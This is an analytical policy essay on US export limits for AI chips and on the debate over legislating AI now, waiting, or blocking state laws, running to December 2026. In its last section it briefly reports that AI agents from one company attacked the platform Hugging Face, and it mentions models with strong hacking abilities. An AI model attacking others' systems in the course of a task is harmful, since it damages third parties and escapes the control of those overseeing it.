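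The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15. It changed how officials decide on license applications, but not which chips need a license. Instead of presuming denial, officials would now review an application case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, was already on sale in the United States, and was going directly from there to China or Macau.

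The limits fit the two chips closely. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the MI325X at 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of 20,800, which is 1% below the limit. Its memory bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s. The government set these limits to fit existing products, whereas two years earlier Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the government's limit. Adding a limit on memory bandwidth corrected the omission that the H20 had exposed, but the H20 easily met the new limit.

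The policy also required exporters to show that the total TPP of a product sent to China would be no more than half the total they had shipped to US customers for domestic use. If Nvidia had supplied a million H200s to US customers, for instance, it could send 500,000 to China, which together would have more than three times the TPP of a million H20s. US customers tend to stop buying a chip once its successor is available, so this cap would level off as the product aged.

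Several other conditions applied:

- Exports couldn't delay any American customer's order, or divert factory capacity from chips at least as advanced for the US market.
- The Chinese recipient had to screen its customers, and the exporter had to list planned remote users from China and seven other places.
- An independent laboratory based in the United States had to test a sample from each shipment before it left the country.

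The bureau expected about 100 more license applications a year. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Kessler as saying, in defense of the change, that "[e]xport controls should evolve with changes in technology". His view is close to the position Sullivan had rejected in 2022. By December 2026, however, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, Faisal reports, and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

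### The position in December 2026

The 2023 limits still determine which chips need a license because of their performance, and the January 2026 figures determine which applications have a chance of approval. Congress may soon turn much of this into law. Support for tighter controls grew in November after a scandal at Nvidia, and lawmakers have been trying to add several bills to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to include three of them. As of December 5, Congress had not passed the package.

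The most important for the performance limits is the AI OVERWATCH Act. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Senator Jim Banks had got it into the Senate's version. As introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) creates two classes of data center chip:

| | "Covered" chips | "Restricted" chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Treatment** | License, after at least 30 days' notice to Congress | No licenses for China |
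| **TPP alone** | 4,800 | 21,000 |
| **TPP with density** | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | 1,600 with 21 |
| **Bandwidth** | Memory 1,400 GB/s, links 1,100 GB/s, or 1,700 together | No test |
| **First marketed after January 1, 2026** | No difference | The TPP and density limits for covered chips apply |

The H200 would remain in the first class, since its TPP is under 21,000 and its density of 19.4 is just under 21. The B200 would fall in the second. The launch date, a new kind of test, would keep Nvidia from responding with another chip just below 21,000, because any data center chip first marketed after that date would face the limit of 4,800. Nvidia could still release a new chip with the H20's TPP and density. Such a chip would escape every limit for restricted chips, however fast its memory, so officials could license it after notifying Congress.

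The bill would also cancel existing licenses. No new ones could be issued until the Commerce Department sent Congress a national AI strategy, for which the bill sets no deadline. Commerce could not change the technical limits until 24 months after that, and then only if a majority of an interagency committee approved and the change would not harm national security. If chips kept improving by about 50% a year, the best American chip would have 2.25 times the B200's TPP after 24 months, and the limit of 21,000 would have fallen from 58% of the best chip's TPP to 26%.

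The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version for the House, uses the same numbers and states that Congress could block a sale by joint resolution. The compromise may differ. Faisal describes a ban of at least 18 months on chips of the B200's generation, and provisions on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers.

The other two bills address problems that no performance limit can solve. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment, which affects how many chips Huawei can produce. The Chip Security Act would require ways to detect chips diverted after export. A committee version from March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives Commerce up to a year to impose this requirement and asks for techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. That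 wording could spare exporters from adopting better methods developed later. Rehman also objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, and says surprise inspections would work better.

### Three ways to set the limit

The changes since 2022 reflect three different ideas of what the limit should follow:

| What the limit follows | Example | Would the H200 be below it? | What raises it |
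|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it is frozen | TPP of 4,800, from 2022 | No | A new rule or law |
| The best American chip, at a set distance | TPP of 21,000, about one generation behind | Yes | The next American chip |
| The best chip the buyer can make | TPP of about 12,500, the level of Huawei's 910C | No | The next Chinese chip |

Of these limits, only a frozen one lets the gap keep growing. If chip performance grows 50% a year, a buyer restricted to chips at the frozen level needs 2.25 times as many to match the best American ones after two years, five times as many after four, and about 11 times as many after six. Officials also don't have to make a new decision each year under pressure from exporters. The main drawback is the loss of sales revenue that helps fund American chip development and might go to Huawei instead. Freezing also becomes awkward as consumer products catch up. Nvidia's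 RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games from 2022, already has a TPP of about 5,300. The OVERWATCH Act exempts chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centers, which avoids a ban on gaming cards but gives buyers a reason to use them in data centers.

A limit that trails the best chip by a fixed amount lets American companies keep selling older products and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American software. Its weakness is that the buyer's disadvantage never grows. If the permitted chip is always two years old, a buyer can match the best chip with 2.25 permitted ones, which a rich company or government could afford. A trailing limit therefore needs a cap on quantity to achieve much, and the January 2026 policy was right to include one. The buyer's absolute capability also keeps growing, so a trailing limit can preserve a lead but can't stop the buyer from eventually having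 enough computing power for a particular dangerous use.

Export limits could be tied to the performance of the buyer's own chips, because withholding something the buyer already has achieves little. Goodman and colleagues reasoned similarly in 1995 when they looked for the lowest limit that officials could enforce. For AI chips, the argument is flawed because a buyer can have a good chip without having enough of them. Selling China a million chips equal to Huawei's 910C would have given it five times Huawei's maximum output for 2025, even though China already had chips that good. This approach also needs reliable figures on Chinese production, and exporters gain if officials overestimate it. In 2001, officials justified a higher limit with an industry forecast about new servers that proved badly wrong.

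Of the three, a frozen limit best serves the aim of a large lead in total computing power, as long as Chinese factories can't supply good chips in large numbers. That could change within a few years, so a freeze should come with a date for reconsidering it. The OVERWATCH Act's date isn't fixed, because the 24 months start whenever the strategy arrives. Commerce would also have to wait to tighten the definition of restricted chips by adding a bandwidth test, though it could extend the license requirement by amending its own control list, to which the bill refers.

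The bill requires the forecast on which the choice depends. The strategy must determine whether China would stop or reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones. It must also estimate, as far as possible, what China could do with AI using only chips made with Chinese equipment.

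## Deciding whether to legislate now, wait or block state laws

The forecasts behind AI laws fail often enough that some people don't want lawmakers to rely on them yet. They agree that nobody knows where AI is going, but they draw three different conclusions from this premise. Some would wait for better evidence before imposing demanding rules. Others would pass rules now, but only ones that produce evidence, such as a duty to report accidents. Still others want Congress to stop states from regulating AI in the meantime. The premise supports some of these conclusions much better than others, though people often conflate them.

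### Three conclusions from one premise

Governor Gavin Newsom made the best-known argument for waiting when he vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. In his veto message, Newsom warned that a law aimed at large models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress. But he wouldn't settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", in effect asking for a better forecast first.

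On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold was no better at identifying dangerous models than it had been a year earlier, and GPT-5, released the month before, probably fell below it. But SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents, so California had in effect moved from waiting to gathering evidence. The delay seems to have done little harm, since there is no publicly known disaster from that year that SB 1047 might have prevented. That is weak evidence about whether waiting is safe in general, because a rare disaster probably wouldn't happen in any given year.

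Rules that gather evidence, such as reporting requirements, can appeal to people with very different expectations about AI. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other researchers called for more transparency from developers and for systems that detect dangers early. They also wanted policymakers to decide in advance which findings would justify which responses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that AI will transform society quickly, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that reducing uncertainty should be a central aim of policy.

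Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed in 2024 that Congress pause new AI rules, including state rules, for a "learning period". One model was a 2004 law that stopped the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft. That law is a weaker precedent than it appears. The spaceflight pause covers passengers who have agreed to the risk, and the agency still protects people on the ground. The agency may also regulate a design feature that has killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to doing so. Congress intended the pause to last eight years but has extended it several times, most recently to 2028.

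Supporters of blocking state laws also object to companies having to follow different rules in each state. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. In an executive order that December, President Trump objected to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Companies would prefer one rule to fifty even if everyone knew exactly how AI would develop. This is a good reason to pass a national law, but a much weaker reason to block state laws before Congress has passed one.

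### How much evidence is enough

After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts led by Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), they agreed that policy should rest on evidence, but they counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. They argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They also found that evidence of models helping novices with chemical or biological weapons had grown in the three months since their draft. The group didn't claim to know whether the most worried experts are right, but warned that if they are, failing to act would have extremely serious consequences.

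The *International AI Safety Report*, by Yoshua Bengio and other experts, described the choice between acting early and waiting as an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the danger impossible to reduce. The better choice depends on how much warning people will get, which also has to be forecast. Governments can ease the dilemma by deciding beforehand what they will do if a model shows a particular ability.

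Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are more suspicious of calls for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they compare these calls to those of tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, which demanded more research to delay regulation. They argue that a high standard of proof leads policymakers to neglect some risks, because familiar, measurable harms are much easier to study than unprecedented ones. Developers also hold much of the evidence and can choose what to publish.

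Casper and colleagues therefore argue that regulation should first aim to gather evidence. They list 15 goals, such as registering models, having outsiders assess risks and protecting whistleblowers. They find that the United States, the EU, China and four other countries could all do much more to meet them.

The comparison with tobacco shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that Newsom or anyone else was doing so. The point about who holds the evidence is stronger because it applies even if every developer is honest. A legislature may wait a long time for evidence if it doesn't require anyone to disclose it.

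### The option value of waiting

Economists have a theory of when it is better to wait. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. A planner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but development can't be undone. If the planner expects to learn more about the land's value, preserving it is worth more than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits suggests, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. Economists call the extra amount an option value.

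Both supporters and opponents of early AI laws can use this result, depending on what they think is hard to undo. Opponents can say that companies driven abroad may never return and that legislatures seldom repeal laws. Supporters can say that nobody can take back a dangerous model once people have copied it. Since legislators can at least amend a bad law, the theory favors acting early when the harm would be permanent and waiting when the harm would be modest and repairable.

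A simple example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a law costs 10, in any unit, and would prevent a harm of 100 that has a 20% chance of happening. Waiting reveals whether the harm is coming, but a law passed at that point prevents only a share f of it. The expected costs are:

- **Pass the law now:** 10.
- **Never pass it:** 20% × 100 = 20.
- **Wait, and pass it only if the harm is coming:** 20% × (10 + 100 × (1 − f)) = 22 − 20f.

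Waiting is better than acting now if 22 − 20f is less than 10, where f is the share of the harm that a late law prevents. This means f has to exceed 60%. If f is 80%, the loss from waiting is 6. If f is 40%, the loss is 14, which is worse than acting now but better than never acting.

Changing one number at a time moves the 60% a long way:

| Change to the example | Share of the harm a late law must prevent for waiting to win |
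|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| The law costs 15 | 40% |
| The law costs 2 | 92% |
| The harm has a 50% chance | 90% |
| The harm is 1,000 | 96% |

The case for waiting is therefore best for expensive laws and poor for cheap ones, provided the cheap ones work.

The example favors acting now by assuming that a law written today would work perfectly. If today's law would prevent only 70% of the harm, perhaps because its compute threshold misses some dangerous models, acting now costs 16, and waiting is better if a late law prevents more than 30% of the harm. The example also assumes that a warning always comes, which favors waiting. If half of all disasters arrived without one, waiting would cost at least 11 even if late laws worked perfectly, so a perfect law passed today, at a cost of 10, would be better.

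A reporting rule can do better than either legislating now or waiting. Suppose a late law would prevent 50% of the harm, so that waiting costs 12. If a reporting rule costs 1 and gives legislators enough warning to prevent 80%, the total cost falls to 7. This is the best argument for rules that gather evidence, but it holds only if legislators act on what they learn.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to the technology itself in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may also do serious damage, and society learns about the danger over time. Companies can't easily stop using it once they depend on it. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first, then faster as it comes to seem less dangerous. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower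 adoption. This policy holds back the technology while people learn, whereas Newsom held back the law. The model leaves out competition between countries, the main reason American officials give for moving fast.

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why late action tends to achieve less. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee which changes it will need. By the time they can, businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing options that are cheap to correct and looking for mistakes early. Adjustable rules and incident reports fit this advice well, but a long ban on new rules does not.

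### Attempts to block state laws

| Measure | Date | Intended effect on state AI laws | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the House budget bill | May 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Compromise in the Senate | June 2025 | No enforcement for five years, with exceptions | Collapsed before the vote |
| Executive order | December 2025 | Lawsuits and pressure on states, but no override | The main state laws are still on the books |
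| Great American AI Act draft | June 2026 | No laws specifically on model development for three years | Sponsors introduced one part as a separate bill |
| Senate negotiators' draft | September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | Talks stalled |

The House passed the ten-year moratorium two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium covered state laws that would "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but spared laws that helped companies use AI. Unlike the spaceflight pause, it had no exception for dangers that became apparent after an accident. It therefore relied on states not needing to respond to anything AI did before 2035, or on Congress responding instead.

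Republican Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters also voted for removal once the compromise had failed.

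The White House then tried to put the same ban into a defense bill, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), an essay by the Massachusetts congresswoman who later cosponsored the main House bills. When that failed too, President Trump signed the executive order of December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and asked for a proposal that Congress could pass. A president can't override state law with an order alone, so the question went back to Congress.

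In the worked example, a moratorium reduces the chance that anyone will act after a warning. If a late law would prevent 80% of the harm, the expected loss from waiting is 6. If only Congress can pass that law, and has a 50% chance of doing so in time, the expected loss rises to 13, which is more than the expected loss from legislating today. Waiting is valuable because lawmakers can act later, which is a reason to oppose a moratorium unless Congress moves quickly. In the 17 months after the Senate vote, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI safety, but Congress did not.

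A moratorium would also have prevented some mistakes by states, but states can correct them, as Colorado did with its law on high-risk AI.

Trahan also disputes the argument that state rules would let China take the lead in AI, noting that California has had a frontier AI law, SB 53, since January and is still home to many of the top companies. That is a fair answer to predictions that companies would leave immediately. It is weaker evidence about stricter laws, because SB 53 costs little to comply with and eleven months is a short time for a company to move.

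### The Great American AI Act draft

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June 2026. It was a compromise between Trahan, who had wanted tougher oversight, and Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium. According to Bullock, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to back an override of state laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

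The federal provisions offered in the trade went further than the state laws on audits and rulemaking. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and again every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year and broad powers to write detailed rules. The draft followed California in giving developers 15 days to report safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, instead of the 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

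In return, states couldn't make or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They could still regulate how companies sell and use AI, and apply general laws to it. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to mainly affect the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Bullock thinks judges would apply the draft more widely. California once banned the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely, and the Supreme Court struck the ban down because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a state rule about selling chatbots might fail if companies could comply only by changing how they train them. Bullock also expects the draft to override part of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child abuse material.

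The sponsors argued for national rules partly on the grounds that a policy for such a transformative technology will last only if both parties write it. They called the draft "the start of a serious national conversation". They made the case for uniformity again in July, when they introduced the frontier safety part as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) cites their summary, which presents uniform standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and quotes Obernolte promising developers "clear rules of the road".

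The patchwork of state frontier safety laws is small so far, because the three laws share almost the same definitions. Bullock gives a better reason for national rules, arguing that states lack the staff and expertise to run a complicated program. Under Illinois's law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to set detailed standards for them. Auditors could compete to cause developers the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors and withdraw the licenses of bad ones, but it would need years to build that expertise, so Bullock wants Congress to start before the need is obvious.

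Even so, Bullock judged the draft worse than no law, mainly because it would block many of the laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The existing state laws were meant as a foundation for later ones. As models become more dangerous and the dangers harder to deny, states will probably pass rules that had no political chance in 2026. Because Congress struggles to pass laws, a federal framework from 2026 might also stay in place long after it had become inadequate.

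The objection depends on two forecasts, that risks will grow quickly within three years and that Congress will respond more slowly than the states. A good deal of evidence supports the second. The first is less certain, but Bullock's argument holds even if it isn't very likely, because blocking state laws does the most damage if the risks do grow. The three-year limit helps only if Congress lets it expire, and the spaceflight pause is a discouraging precedent.

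Bullock would accept overriding only the three frontier laws, in exchange for federal rules on the same subjects. This seems a sensible compromise, because the states would lose only what Congress had replaced. Under the draft, an auditor could find a developer's safeguards inadequate, but it was unclear whether anyone could make the developer fix them. This gap in federal powers would matter more if states couldn't act.

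Others objected that the federal rules were too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The House Democrats' AI commission said the plan "does not meet the enormity of the moment". In response, Bullock asked which existing bill did.

### The export order on Claude Fable 5

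On June 12, 2026, about a week after the draft came out, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Officials were worried about its hacking abilities. The order forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether, presumably because a company can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses an online service.

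Bullock uses the order as an example of what happens when the government has no statute to rely on. He takes no side on whether the danger justified the order. He objects that a serious risk apparently caught officials by surprise, and that they responded with powers designed for other purposes, on a possibly weak legal basis and without giving the company due process. If Congress doesn't act, he expects security agencies to make more decisions of this kind, case by case.

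The episode can also support the opposite view. The government restricted a worrying model within days, without a new law, so a late response may prevent more harm than advocates of early legislation assume. But officials could act because Anthropic had announced what its models could do and because a company controlled access to the model. An export order would have achieved little against a model that people had already downloaded. The order also led to every American customer losing access to the model, although the rule was about foreigners.

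The order changes the comparison between legislating and waiting, because the worked example assumes that regulation burdens nobody until lawmakers pass a law. In June 2026, a sudden restriction hurt Anthropic and its customers while Congress was still waiting. A company that opposes a statute because it wants freedom to plan should compare the statute with orders like this one, since the company is unlikely to escape regulation altogether.

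### Congress in December 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders and called recent incidents "warning shots." They said committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). That same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

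The Senate's most ambitious effort was a bipartisan draft that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps against harm (a "duty of care"). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would let the government stop the release of unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to come after the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) partly attributed the lack of consensus to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

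Members of both parties acknowledged in writing that the evidence had arrived, but Congress passed nothing before the election. This weakens the argument, made in 2024 and 2025, that lawmakers could safely wait because they would act once the evidence arrived. A few months is very little time to pass federal legislation, but an early warning may not give lawmakers more than that.

In November, Democrats won both chambers, and they take control in January 2027. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado complained in a letter released on November 19 that the Senate was acting too slowly (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper 2026). He proposed a special committee on AI to help it keep pace, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, replied with a plan that combines two of the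 approaches in this debate. He wants enforceable rules immediately, including mandatory independent evaluations, while Congress works on a longer-term system that can adapt to new advances (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories and require developers to report near misses as well as incidents. If a developer failed to control a catastrophic risk, the government could order specific fixes or pause a model. These powers would close the enforcement gap in the June draft, which was mainly about gathering evidence.

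These bills still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all vote. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to get past a filibuster and at least 11 to override a veto.

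Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, nevertheless told Reuters that legislation is much more likely than people expect, because a crisis could build enough support or Democrats could attach AI rules to a must-pass bill. Otherwise, a federal law may have to wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029. Until then, states would remain free to write the laws that Bullock expects them to need.
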